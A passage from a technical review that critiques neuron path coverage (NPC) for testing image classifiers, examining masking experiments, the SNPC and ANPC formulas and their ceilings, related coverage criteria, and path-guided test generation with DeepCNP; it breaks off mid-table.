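Neither explanation fits well with another of their results. They also built abstract paths, which merge the critical paths of many training images, keeping the most frequent neurons. One version used a single abstract path per class and kept only neurons found on more than 90% of the individual paths. On SADL-2, this left 4.1% of each layer, and masking those neurons changed 90.9% of predictions. The top fifth of an individual path is almost the same size (a fifth of 20.9%, or 4.2%) and is chosen for the particular image, yet masking it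 had a tenth of the effect. Perhaps the neurons that a class has in common matter far more than those with the highest relevance for a given image, which would be a problem for a method that ranks neurons by relevance. Or one of the figures may be wrong.

A single abstract path per class worked poorly on SADL-1. Masking it changed 73.6% of predictions and masking the rest changed 59.8%, so the path did not affect predictions much more than the rest did. With seven abstract paths per class, the rates were 88.7% and 9.5%.

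### The missing control

All five networks choose among ten classes. If the classes were equally common and masking damaged a network so badly that it gave the same answer to every image, 90% of its predictions would change. The baseline for comparison is therefore 90%, not zero. SADL-1 at α = 0.7 had a rate of 89.3%, which is no better than this baseline. The networks at 100% exceeded it, so masking their paths must have moved them away from their original answers specifically.

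Some of that effect follows from the definition of the path. Under the simple rule for relevance propagation, and ignoring biases, the relevance of a neuron in the last hidden layer is exactly what it adds to the winning score. In the earlier example, the relevances are 5, 2.5, 2, 1 and −0.5, and the path at α = 0.8 holds the first three neurons. We can therefore calculate, without running the masked network, that masking those three cuts the winning score from 10 to 0.5, while masking the other two leaves it at 9.5. The experiment does add information about the rival classes' scores and about earlier layers, where the effects of masking pass through further ReLUs.

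Comparing a small path with a large remainder also overstates the difference between them, because many neurons in a ReLU network output zero for any one image. These neurons have no relevance under the simple rule, so they fall outside the path, and setting them to zero changes nothing. In a layer of 100 neurons with 60 at zero and 13 on the path, masking the other 87 changes only 27 values.

A fair control would mask the same number of randomly chosen active neurons, preferably with similar activations. None of Xie and colleagues' masking experiments includes a random control. Judging by the results for the five groups, masking the critical path would probably have a larger effect than masking random neurons on most of these networks, but the published figures don't show how much larger.

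### States that normal inputs never produce

Another objection is that masking puts the network into states that no real image would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for experiments that overwrite a network's internal values. It proves that, for almost any shape of the natural data, swapping individual values between inputs will eventually produce combinations outside that shape.

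Suppose two neurons' values for one class always lie within a circle of radius 2 around (10, 10). The points (12, 10) and (10, 12) are both on its edge. Taking the first value from (12, 10) and the second from (10, 12) gives (12, 12), which is 2.8 from the centre and outside the circle. Masking can move the values much further, since setting the first neuron to zero at the centre gives (0, 10), which is 10 away.

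Such a state may be harmless if the next layer's weights cancel the difference. But it can activate pathways that normal inputs leave unused, and Grant and colleagues constructed examples in which these pathways produced the behaviour the experimenter expected. A masking experiment could then appear to confirm a critical path when the behaviour came from these other pathways.

Khakzar and colleagues partly defend using zero. They argue that a ReLU neuron detects a feature, so an output of zero means the feature is absent. That makes zero a more natural blank value for a neuron than a black pixel is for an image. The argument works best when only one neuron is set to zero, since an image with one feature missing is ordinary, but NPC's test removes the strongest evidence for the answer from every layer at once.

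*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the objection into a formal requirement. It defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of interventions and the model's training covered the altered states those interventions create. Dropout, a common training method that sets random neurons to zero, would partly meet the second condition, but it doesn't single out the most relevant neurons for each image.

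Deletion tests have produced misleading results. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports an experiment on ResNet-18, an image classifier, that deleted the locations ranked most important by several attribution methods. At the input, relevance propagation was one of the two methods that caused the steepest drop in confidence, which counts in its favor. At the final layer, most methods changed the prediction after the first deletion, including some that had located the object poorly. The paper attributes this to the pattern of the deletions, which disrupted the network without identifying the relevant regions. NPC also masks inside the network, where changing a prediction may be just as easy.

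One remedy is to retrain the network on the damaged inputs, as Khakzar and colleagues did for pixels. They deleted the pixels that each method rated most important, retrained the network, and measured how far accuracy fell. If accuracy stays high, the deleted pixels were not essential. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574 when they calculated contributions for neurons and traced them back to pixels, and 0.741 when they applied the same method directly to pixels (lower is better). Grad-CAM, an established method, scored 0.584. The result supports choosing paths by contribution, but it doesn't test NPC's selector. Repeating the experiment for masked neurons would take a lot of computation, since Khakzar and colleagues needed 105 rounds of retraining for each dataset.

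### When a smaller network gives the same answer

In the second half of NPC's experiment, as with the learned gates in the previous section, a smaller network can give the same answer through a different path. Khakzar and colleagues designed their pruning algorithm to exploit this weakness. At each step, the algorithm removes the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect on the output. It deliberately leaves inactive neurons in place, and some of them become active later.

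NPC avoids this failure. Under the simple rule, its path never includes inactive neurons, so they stay at zero when Xie and colleagues mask every neuron off the path. The values of neurons on the path can still change, because masking removes many of their inputs.

To see what different pathways encode, Khakzar and colleagues restricted a network to 2% of its neurons and searched for an image that maximized its response. For a photograph of figs, the search produced an image of figs when they selected the neurons by contribution. Most pathways selected by pruning gave images resembling noise, but the one whose gates started fully open also gave recognizable features. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron selected by contribution in the final convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye. These examples favour the general approach behind NPC, although the contribution methods used gradients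 rather than relevance propagation.

### How far to trust relevance

If the relevance scores are wrong, the path will be wrong too. The conservation rule doesn't prevent this, because it only constrains the scores' total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some researchers use this property as a test of faithfulness, and that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. A more informative test is to change the network's internal values and compare the effects with the scores.

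Relevance propagation did very well on such a test in *RelP*, by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025). They compared its estimates with the results of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from a second input and records the change in the output. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which a language model had to work out which of two people received an object. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the estimates from relevance propagation had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients.

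NPC ranks single neurons, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added up the scores within each component, so a high correlation in their results doesn't establish that the ranking of single neurons is right. They also started from the difference between two answers' scores, while NPC starts from the winning score alone. On the toy input (0.3, 0.8), starting from class 1's lead over class 2 gives A a relevance of −2 and C a relevance of 3, so the critical path becomes {C} instead of {A}. Both paths are correct accounts of the same calculation, but {A} explains why class 1's score was high, while {C} explains why class 1 beat class 2, which seems closer to what a tester wants to know about a decision.

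The propagation rules also matter. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used different rules for different kinds of layer. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of models trained on biological data, describes choosing the rules by trying several combinations on each architecture, deleting inputs in order of relevance, and keeping the combination whose ranking best predicts the damage to the model's output. A tester could do the same before extracting NPC's paths.

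Other attribution methods have done worse when researchers checked them against interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a widely used method that estimates each feature's average contribution, on 116 internal features of a language model. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of altering a feature, and they did not reliably predict the effect's direction. The experiment did not include relevance propagation, so it doesn't contradict *RelP*, but the result makes it risky to assume that a neuron with a high score has a large effect. Critical-path extraction relies on that assumption at every layer.

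### Correlation and cause

As the previous section noted, a neuron can be active for a class without affecting that class's score. NPC is less prone to this problem than selectors that use only neuron outputs, and masking provides some causal evidence for NPC because it is an intervention. However, masking a whole path shows the effect of the group, not how one neuron on the path affects the next.

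Ji, Ma and colleagues tried to measure those links directly in *CC* (2023), which introduced causality-aware coverage. They argue that earlier criteria, including path-based ones, do not adequately represent how one neuron influences later ones. Guo and colleagues say the method treats the network as a structural causal model, a graph in which an arrow from one neuron to another means that the first affects the second. By their account, it infers the arrows from the network's activity on a set of inputs, compares the resulting graph with a reference graph, and bases the score on which reference arrows the tests can falsify.

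Ji and colleagues report that their causality-aware coverage criterion outperformed earlier ones on real, adversarial and backdoor inputs (the last carry a hidden trigger that makes a tampered network misbehave). In the 2025 thesis *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, Ji also warns that spurious relationships in the data can make methods based on correlation give misleading results. Causality-aware coverage scores how well a test suite exercises causal relations between neurons. Unlike NPC, it doesn't try to identify the neurons responsible for a particular answer. Its success would therefore be a reason to replace critical paths and wouldn't show that they are correct.

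### Whether similar decisions have similar paths

Masking tests one path at a time, but a coverage score depends on differences between paths. Xie and colleagues therefore checked whether similar decisions have similar paths, using 100 correctly classified images from each class. They compared paths by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined, and averaged it over the layers.

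The table gives their results at α = 0.8. The last column is a rough estimate of the similarity between two random sets of the same width.

| Data and network | Same class | Different classes | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SADL-1 | 62.8% | 39.1% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, SADL-2 | 56.5% | 41.8% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 60.9% | 26.0% | 7% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 54.5% | 36.5% | 17% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 60.8% | 41.6% | 35% |

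Paths within a class are clearly more alike in every network. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 60.9% means that two images of the same class share about three-quarters of their critical neurons, if their paths are the same size. Images of different classes share about two-fifths, which is still far more than chance. Wider paths blur the distinction. At α = 1, AlexNet's similarities are 78.3% within a class and 75.4% between classes. (Some entries may be misprints. Similarity should rise with α, but the within-class figure for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is 86.5% at α = 0.7, well above the 60.9% at 0.8.)

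These results don't show that relevance is needed to separate the classes. Images of the same class look alike, so almost any record of the network's activity would be more similar within a class than between classes. Pei and colleagues' counts of active neurons in LeNet-5, reported in the first section, work out to a similarity of roughly 79% within a class and 38% between classes. This gap is at least as large as SADL-1's on the same kind of digits, and the counts use no relevance scores. Comparing critical paths with activity counts on the same network would settle whether critical paths separate the classes any better.

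Xie and colleagues also clustered the paths within each class to look for different kinds of decision. On SADL-1, paths in the same cluster averaged 70.8% similarity, while paths in different clusters of the same class averaged 38.1%, about the same as paths from different classes. They took this as a sign that a network can recognize one class in several ways. Clustering by similarity will produce some gap like this in almost any data, so the images in each cluster are more persuasive than the averages. One cluster of fours contained digits that look like nines, and one cluster of fives contained digits written at a slight slant.

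## How paths are turned into a coverage score

Nearly every image has its own critical path, so counting the different paths in a test suite would mostly count its images. Ma and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern, with nearly every photograph having its own list of most active neurons. Xie and colleagues instead reduce the training data to a few dozen typical paths and measure how closely each test input's path matches them. The second premise of the coverage argument is that a suite with a higher score has exercised more of the network's decision logic. This can be true only if these matches are a good substitute for the paths themselves.

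### From training inputs to typical paths

NPC builds the typical paths in four steps:

1. Extract the critical path of every training input, and group the inputs by the class that the network predicts for them (which is not always the correct one).
2. Write each path as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each neuron on the path. Within each class, divide the rows into *k* clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each row to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its rows.
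3. In each cluster, calculate every neuron's weight, which is the share of the cluster's paths that include it.
4. Keep the neurons whose weight exceeds a threshold β. These form the cluster's abstract path.

For a cluster *C* and a layer *i*, the last two steps are

$$w_t = \frac{|\{x \in C : t \in s_i^x\}|}{|C|}, \qquad \hat{s}_i = \{t : w_t > \beta\}$$

where $s_i^x$ is the set of critical neurons for input *x* and $\hat{s}_i$ is the abstract path's set for the same layer.

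Suppose a cluster holds five training images. In one layer, three of them have the critical neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, one has {1, 2, 3, 5} and one has {1, 2, 4, 6}. Neurons 1 and 2 have a weight of 1, neurons 3 and 4 have 0.8, and neurons 5 and 6 have 0.2. With β = 0.7, the abstract layer is {1, 2, 3, 4}. With β = 0.8, it shrinks to {1, 2}, because a neuron is included only if its weight exceeds β.

An abstract path need not match the path of any real image. If four images have the neuron sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, every neuron has a weight of 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 then gives {1, 2, 3, 4}, which is not the path of any of the four images.

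A network with *n* classes has *n* × *k* abstract paths. Xie and colleagues call the collection the decision graph and compare it to a program's control flow graph. In a control flow graph, a programmer can see where two routes separate and which condition sends the program down each one. Their definition of the decision graph contains only the paths, with no edges or branch points, so it is closer to a catalogue of typical cases.

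The clusters behind the catalogue may also differ greatly in size. For SADL-1, the average similarities from the previous section are 70.8% within a cluster, 38.1% between clusters of one class, and 62.8% for a class as a whole. If the four clusters in each class were the same size, only a quarter of the pairs of images in a class would share a cluster, and the class average would be about 46%. Assuming the three averages come from comparable images, an average of 62.8% requires about three-quarters of the pairs to share a cluster, which is only possible if one cluster holds at least three-quarters of the class. Every abstract path has the same share of the final score, so a small cluster of unusual images would count as much as the one that holds most of the class.

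### SNPC: comparing the neurons on the path

The first of NPC's two scores is structure-based neuron path coverage, or SNPC. For each test input, the tester looks up the abstract paths for the class that the network predicted and compares the input's path with each of them, one layer at a time. The comparison uses Jaccard similarity, as in the previous section:

$$J = \frac{|s_l^x \cap \hat{s}_l|}{|s_l^x \cup \hat{s}_l|}$$

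The range from 0 to 1 is divided into *m* equal buckets, and each layer of each abstract path has its own set of them. SNPC is the share of all these buckets that the suite covers:

$$\text{SNPC}(X) = \frac{|\{b^{\,l}_{x,\hat{p}} : x \in X,\ \hat{p} \in G_{f(x)},\ l \in f\}|}{n \cdot k \cdot L \cdot m}$$

Here *X* is the test suite, $G_{f(x)}$ is the set of abstract paths for the predicted class, $b^{\,l}_{x,\hat{p}}$ is the bucket that input *x* covers at layer *l* of abstract path $\hat{p}$, and *L* is the number of layers.

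The table works through several inputs for one layer, with {1, 2, 3, 4} as the abstract path's set and ten buckets.

| Input's critical neurons | Shared | In either set | Similarity | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 8 |
| {2, 3, 5} | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| {1, 4, 6} | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9} | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| {5, 6, 7} | 0 | 7 | 0 | none |

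Each bucket includes its upper limit but not its lower one, so 0.4 belongs to bucket 4 and a similarity of exactly 0 belongs to no bucket. The six inputs cover four of the ten buckets.

The buckets come from an earlier method, surprise coverage. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measured how far a test input's activations lie from those of the training data, divided that distance into buckets, and counted how many buckets a test suite reached. They acknowledged that this differs from statement coverage of a program, because there is no finite list of targets and one input can cover only one bucket.

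### A ceiling on the score

SNPC has a similar restriction. One input covers one bucket for each layer of each abstract path in its predicted class, which makes *k* × *L* buckets out of *n* × *k* × *L* × *m*. Its largest possible contribution is therefore

$$\frac{k \cdot L}{n \cdot k \cdot L \cdot m} = \frac{1}{n \cdot m}$$

Xie and colleagues used 200 buckets and networks with ten classes, so one input can raise coverage by at most 1/2,000, or 0.05 percentage points. Their experiment on whether the score responds to errors used suites of 1,000 tests, which cannot exceed 50% coverage. The plots from that experiment don't show this limit because they give rescaled changes in coverage.

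The maximum possible score is lower if the predictions are unbalanced. Each class has a tenth of the buckets, so a suite whose inputs all get the same prediction cannot score above 10%, however many inputs it has. The formula therefore gives some advantage to suites with balanced predictions once a suite has more than 200 tests.

With more classes, the maximum possible coverage is much lower. Xie and colleagues used only the first ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to save computation. With all 1,000 and the same number of buckets, ImageNet's 50,000 test images could reach at most 25% coverage.

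### What raises the score

The SNPC formula counts the ranges of similarity, or buckets, that a suite covers, although Guo and colleagues describe SNPC as the proportion of unique critical paths that the suite exercises. In the table above, the sets {2, 3, 5} and {1, 4, 6} have no neuron in common, but both have a similarity of 0.4, so together they cover one bucket. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} are nearly the same but cover two buckets. Using 200 buckets instead of ten would not separate the first pair, because their similarities are exactly equal.

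Comparing each input with several abstract paths reduces this problem. If the class had a second abstract path with {2, 3, 5, 7} in this layer, {2, 3, 5} would have a similarity of 0.75 to it and {1, 4, 6} would have 0. Xie and colleagues give this as their reason for using every abstract path in the class. One path might represent white dogs and another dogs with long ears, and a test image could resemble both to different degrees. With four or seven abstract paths and many layers, two very different paths will probably have different similarity values somewhere. The score still depends on their similarity to the abstract paths, and it can rise when a new path differs only slightly from one the suite already has.

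To cover all the buckets for "seven", a tester needs inputs that the network classifies as sevens at every level of similarity to its usual sevens, including almost no similarity. An image of random noise that the network classifies as a seven could fill one of the low buckets, and it would count as much as a real seven in unusual handwriting. Kim and colleagues set an upper limit on surprise to avoid this problem in their own method, because a traffic sign may be extremely surprising to a network that classifies animals but is irrelevant to testing it. SNPC's only such limit is that it has no bucket for a similarity of zero.

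The score can also miss one kind of error. Xie and colleagues say that a network can fail either by using logic it has not learned properly or by using the wrong logic, as when a dog's path resembles a cat's. SNPC can register the first kind as an unusually low similarity. In the second kind, if the network classifies a dog as a cat, the tester compares the dog's path with the abstract paths for cats. The closer the match, the more likely it is that ordinary cat images have already covered that similarity bucket, in which case the mistake adds nothing to the score.

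### How the settings limit the score

Xie and colleagues use the masking test from the previous section to choose NPC's parameters α, β and *k*, which determine the paths. They look for settings where masking an abstract path changes most predictions, masking the rest changes few, and the path is narrow. In 39 of 48 comparisons, adding clusters raised the share of predictions changed by masking the path or left it the same. On AlexNet, with one abstract path per class and β = 0.9, masking the path changed 50.9% of predictions and masking the rest changed 37.6%. With the chosen settings, the figures were 99.5% and 4.4%.

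This procedure checks how well the abstract paths represent decisions, but not whether test inputs can reach the buckets. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is at most the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, and it reaches that limit when the larger set contains the smaller. The published widths therefore give a rough upper limit on similarity for each network.

| Network | α | *k* | β | Average width of an input's path | Average width of an abstract path | Highest similarity at those widths |
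|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 (MNIST) | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 12.8% | 14.6% | 0.88 |
| SADL-2 (CIFAR-10) | 0.7 | 7 | 0.9 | 20.9% | 5.4% | 0.26 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 0.9 | 7 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 8.7% | 0.49 |
| AlexNet (SVHN) | 0.7 | 4 | 0.6 | 23.0% | 18.5% | 0.80 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 | 41.1% | 49.0% | 0.84 |

On SADL-2, a path of average width cannot reach a similarity above 0.26, even if it includes every neuron on the abstract path, because it also contains many other neurons. About three-quarters of the buckets are therefore out of its reach. An input with a much narrower path could reach a higher similarity. The limit is approximate because widths vary between layers and inputs, but it suggests that 100% coverage is not a realistic target on this network.

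Coverage is also limited in small layers, because similarity can take only a few values there. If a layer has ten neurons and four are on the abstract path, only 22 similarities above zero are possible, so no test suite can fill more than 22 of that layer's 200 buckets. The problem disappears in layers with thousands of neurons.

Unreachable buckets matter little when a tester compares two suites on the same network, since both scores have the same denominator, but they make a single score hard to interpret. A score of 20% might mean that the suite has missed most of the network's behaviour or that it has nearly reached the highest possible score, and a tester cannot tell which by comparing it with another network's score.

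### ANPC: comparing activations along the path

SNPC gives the same result for two inputs with the same critical neurons, even if those neurons are barely active for one input and strongly active for the other. Xie and colleagues' second score, activation-based neuron path coverage (ANPC), takes activation values into account. For each cluster in the predicted class, the tester finds the training input x′ whose critical path is most similar to that of the test input x. The tester then measures the distance between the two inputs' activations, using only the neurons on the cluster's abstract path:

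$$D_l = \lVert A(x, \hat{p}_l) - A(x', \hat{p}_l) \rVert$$

where *A* lists the activations of the abstract path's neurons in layer *l*. The range from 0 to an upper limit *U* is divided into *m* buckets, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for SNPC, including the ceiling of 1/(*n* × *m*) per input. A distance above *U* covers no bucket.

Suppose the abstract layer is again {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the chosen training image has activations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 there. A test image with activations of 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.7 differs by −0.4 in the first neuron and 0.3 in the second, so the distance is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. With ten buckets and *U* = 2, each bucket is 0.2 wide, and the image covers the third bucket. Another test image has the same critical path but activations of 1.5, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.7. Its distance is 1, so it covers the fifth bucket. SNPC would place both test images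 in the same bucket.

Xie and colleagues set *U* to 2.0, the same limit they used for the distance-based version of surprise coverage. In that version, however, the limit applies to a ratio. Kim and colleagues divide the distance from a test input to the nearest training input of the same class by the distance from that training input to the nearest one of another class, so the units cancel out. ANPC uses the distance itself, so the same limit can be loose in one layer and strict in another. If every neuron on the abstract path differs by 0.1, the distance is 1 in a layer with 100 such neurons and 3 in a layer with 900. In the wider layer, the input would exceed the limit and add nothing to the coverage score.

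An ANPC score can change even when the network's behaviour does not. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases that feed a layer and halving the weights that lead out of it would leave every output the same but double all of ANPC's distances in that layer. SNPC would not change under the simple relevance rule, because each neuron's activation times its outgoing weight would stay the same. A tester could correct ANPC for this by rescaling each layer's distances relative to those found in the training data.

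To fill ANPC's lowest buckets, an input must be almost a copy of a training image. With 200 buckets, the first covers distances up to 0.01. Near-copies make poor tests because the network has probably learned to classify the originals correctly, but filling one of these buckets raises the coverage score as much as filling any other.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found that surprise measures on MNIST could vary greatly when they retrained the same network from different random starting weights. ANPC may share this weakness because it also relies on activations and on a search for the closest training input. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation on retrained copies before treating a small difference in coverage as meaningful.

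Adding a test can never lower SNPC or ANPC, and the order of the tests does not affect them, because both scores count the covered buckets. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, call these two properties core principles of a coverage criterion and show that neural coverage (NLC), a newer score based on how the neurons in a layer vary together, satisfies neither.

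### Importance-driven coverage: combinations in one layer

Two years before NPC, *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) used relevance propagation to build a coverage score. Its importance-driven coverage (IDC) works on a single layer, usually the last hidden one. The tester adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data, keeps the few neurons with the highest totals, and uses k-means to divide each one's activation values into clusters. The number of clusters is chosen automatically, based on how well separated they are, so this step does not need a hand-set threshold.

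The coverage score is the share of cluster combinations that the test suite reaches. A combination consists of one cluster from each important neuron, so three neurons with two, three and two clusters give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Each test input belongs to the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its activations.

This comes closer than SNPC to counting different behaviours, because two inputs cover the same item only if all the important neurons are in similar states. However, the number of combinations grows very fast as neurons are added. With six important neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues had between 64 and 486 combinations, depending on the network. With twelve, they had between 4,096 and 69,984, and MNIST's 10,000 test images could cover at most 14% of the 69,984. Using all 84 neurons in LeNet-5's last hidden layer, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵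 combinations.

Some combinations are also unreachable. If two neurons respond to the same feature and always rise and fall together, no normal input will make one high and the other low, but the formula still counts those combinations.

The choice of layer also affects the coverage score. With four important neurons, the same test images covered 33.9% of the combinations in LeNet-4's first convolutional layer, 81.6% in its second and 86.0% in its fully connected layer. NPC avoids this choice by including every layer, but it then gives an early layer that detects edges the same weight as the last hidden layer.

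Gerasimou and colleagues tested the second premise more directly than Xie and colleagues did. They made two altered copies of each test set, adding noise to the 2% of pixels most relevant to the decision in one and to the same number of random pixels in the other. A score that measures decision logic should rise more with the first copy. IDC did so on every network, but the differences were small. On LeNet-4 with six important neurons, IDC rose from 58.8% to 65.8% with noise in the relevant pixels and to 64.2% with noise in random ones. That difference of 1.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.7 points. The result was clearer on Dave-2, a network that steers a car, where IDC rose from 19.1% to 28.5% with noise in the relevant pixels and to 26.0% with noise in random ones. The standard deviations there were 1.1 points. On the larger networks, most older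 scores rose more with random noise than with noise in the relevant pixels. The same experiment would be a good test of SNPC and ANPC.

They also included a random control, which NPC's masking tests lack. When they changed the relevant pixels of an image, the activations of LeNet-4's important neurons changed by 4.79 on average, compared with 1.09 for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Some of that gap may be only because important neurons have larger activations to begin with.

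### Markov chain coverage: links between layers

NPC's paths do not record which neuron passed its signal to which. Shi, Yin and Shi (2025) try to restore some of this information in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*. They use relevance propagation to find the critical neurons, then build a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from the current state to each possible next state. They do this for both the training data and the test data, and compare the two sets of probabilities with KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

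For example, suppose that when neuron A is critical in the training data, the chain moves to neuron P 80% of the time and to neuron Q 20% of the time. If the test data splits evenly between P and Q, the divergence of the test data from the training data is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

The divergence would be zero if the proportions were the same. According to Guo and colleagues, the method sorts the layers' divergences into buckets and reports the share of buckets covered.

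Shi and colleagues report that the score rises as they add classes and new samples to a suite. A measure of diversity should rise in these cases, but so do many simpler scores, including a count of the predicted classes. Their method could detect a suite that uses familiar neurons in unfamiliar sequences, which SNPC would miss. But like SNPC, it measures difference from the training data, so it needs a way to exclude inputs that differ only because they are meaningless.

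### Running time and memory

Xie and colleagues measured how long the scores take to compute on suites of 1,000 images. The table gives the times in seconds, and those for SNPC and ANPC include path extraction.

| Network | SNPC | ANPC | Path extraction alone | *k*-multisection | Distance-based surprise | IDC | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
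| SADL-2 | 47.3 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 26.8 | 166.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 91.2 | 135.5 | 35.1 | 54.7 | 73.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AlexNet | 29.5 | 57.0 | 13.4 | 104.3 | 136.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 119.8 | 203.2 | 59.7 | 146.4 | 173.3 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

SNPC and ANPC take about 0.01 to 0.2 seconds per image, which is fast enough for scoring a finished test suite. IDC is 8 to 58 times as fast as SNPC because it uses relevance propagation only on the training data and compares activations in one layer. Path extraction takes 29% to 50% of SNPC's total time, depending on the network, and later steps, such as comparing paths, take the rest.

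These figures leave out preparation, which for NPC includes extracting a path for every training image. At the speed in the table, that would take about half an hour for VGG16 and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, not counting clustering. For the full ImageNet training set of over a million images, it would take more than 16 hours. A tester has to do this once per network, and again whenever the network is retrained.

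ANPC also searches the training data for each test. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so a suite of 1,000 tests requires around six million path comparisons, unless the software uses a shortcut. SNPC needs only four comparisons per test on the same network. Distance-based surprise requires a similar search. Weiss and colleagues cut the search time by up to 97% with more efficient code that gives the same results, and cut it further by searching only a sample of the training data, which gave comparable results. Either method might speed up ANPC.

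Memory is less of a problem for SNPC. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) counts one stored value per neuron for neuron coverage and *k* + 2 for *k*-multisection coverage. At *k* = 1,000, *k*-multisection coverage stores about 16 million values for a network with 16,000 neurons. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, SNPC needs about 224,000 buckets (10 classes × 7 clusters × 16 layers × 200 buckets), plus the 70 abstract paths. ANPC also needs the training images' paths and activations, which take far more space.

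### Classifiers and feedforward networks only

Xie and colleagues limit NPC to classifiers and say that relevance propagation does not support regression, where a network outputs a number such as a steering angle. But Gerasimou and colleagues applied it to Dave-2, which predicts steering angles. The harder problem is that NPC first groups the training data by predicted class, and a regression network has no classes. Guo and colleagues suggest dropping the classes from such criteria and using the whole training distribution. For NPC, that would mean clustering all the paths together. One input could then cover up to 1/200 of the buckets instead of 1/2,000.

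Recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same layer repeatedly, are harder to handle. Xie and colleagues propose unrolling the loop so that each repetition becomes a separate layer. An eight-word sentence would then have eight layers and a twelve-word sentence twelve, but SNPC has no rule for comparing paths of different lengths. Even if two sentences were the same length, the fifth layer might process a verb in one and a noun in the other. Guo and colleagues point out that an unrolled layer does not keep the same meaning across sequences, so a low similarity between two paths could reflect word order rather than a different way of reaching the answer.

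## Generating test inputs by aligning paths

To generate new tests, testers usually use coverage-guided fuzzing, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the altered copies that raise the coverage score. DeepCNP instead changes an input until the network's internal activity matches a critical path chosen beforehand.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. For an image classifier, the loop goes like this:

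1. Choose a seed from a pool of images with known labels.
2. Mutate it, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening it.
3. Run the network on the mutant and record the neurons' outputs.
4. Check that the mutant is still an acceptable image, and whether the network now gives a wrong answer.
5. If the mutant raised the coverage, add it to the pool so that later rounds can mutate it again.

Suppose the pool for the toy network contains only (0, 1), which activates neurons A and C. The tester uses neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. The loop drops the mutant (0, 0.9) because it activates the same two neurons, but keeps (0.1, −0.1) because it activates B. Coverage is now 100%, so the score can't guide the search any further.

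Random mutation is slow, and a tester who can read the network's weights can find useful inputs faster. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. The tester selects some neurons (ten in the paper's experiments), calculates how each pixel affects their combined output, and changes the pixels to increase that output. The tester repeats this step, keeping each changed image that covers something new and stays within a set distance of the original.

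The choice of neurons matters a lot. Lee and colleagues found that DLFuzz, an earlier tool with fixed rules for choosing them, did worse than a naive random approach on one large network. Their tool, Adapt, learns which neurons to choose during testing, using 29 yes-or-no features describing such things as a neuron's layer and how often it has been active. On average, Adapt was three times as effective as the other techniques at raising coverage and six times as effective at finding adversarial inputs.

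Both versions of the loop still generate tests with coverage as the goal. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reported that some researchers doubted this goal was meaningful.

### DeepCNP: choosing the destination first

Liu and colleagues argue that coverage-guided fuzzing has trouble finding defects in a network's decision logic, and that mutating randomly chosen seeds produces many invalid tests. DeepCNP instead picks a target path from those it has built from the training data, selects seeds that are easy to align with it, and mutates each seed until its path matches the target. It sets the mutant's label during alignment, so the tester knows in advance which wrong answer to expect.

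The toy network can illustrate the idea, with NPC's path rule at α = 0.7 standing in for DeepCNP's. The seed (0.3, 0.8) belongs to class 1 and has the path {A}. The target is {C}, the path of the class 3 input (0, 1). Lowering x₁ reduces A and increases C:

| Input | A | C | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Answer | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.8) | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 | class 1 | {A} |
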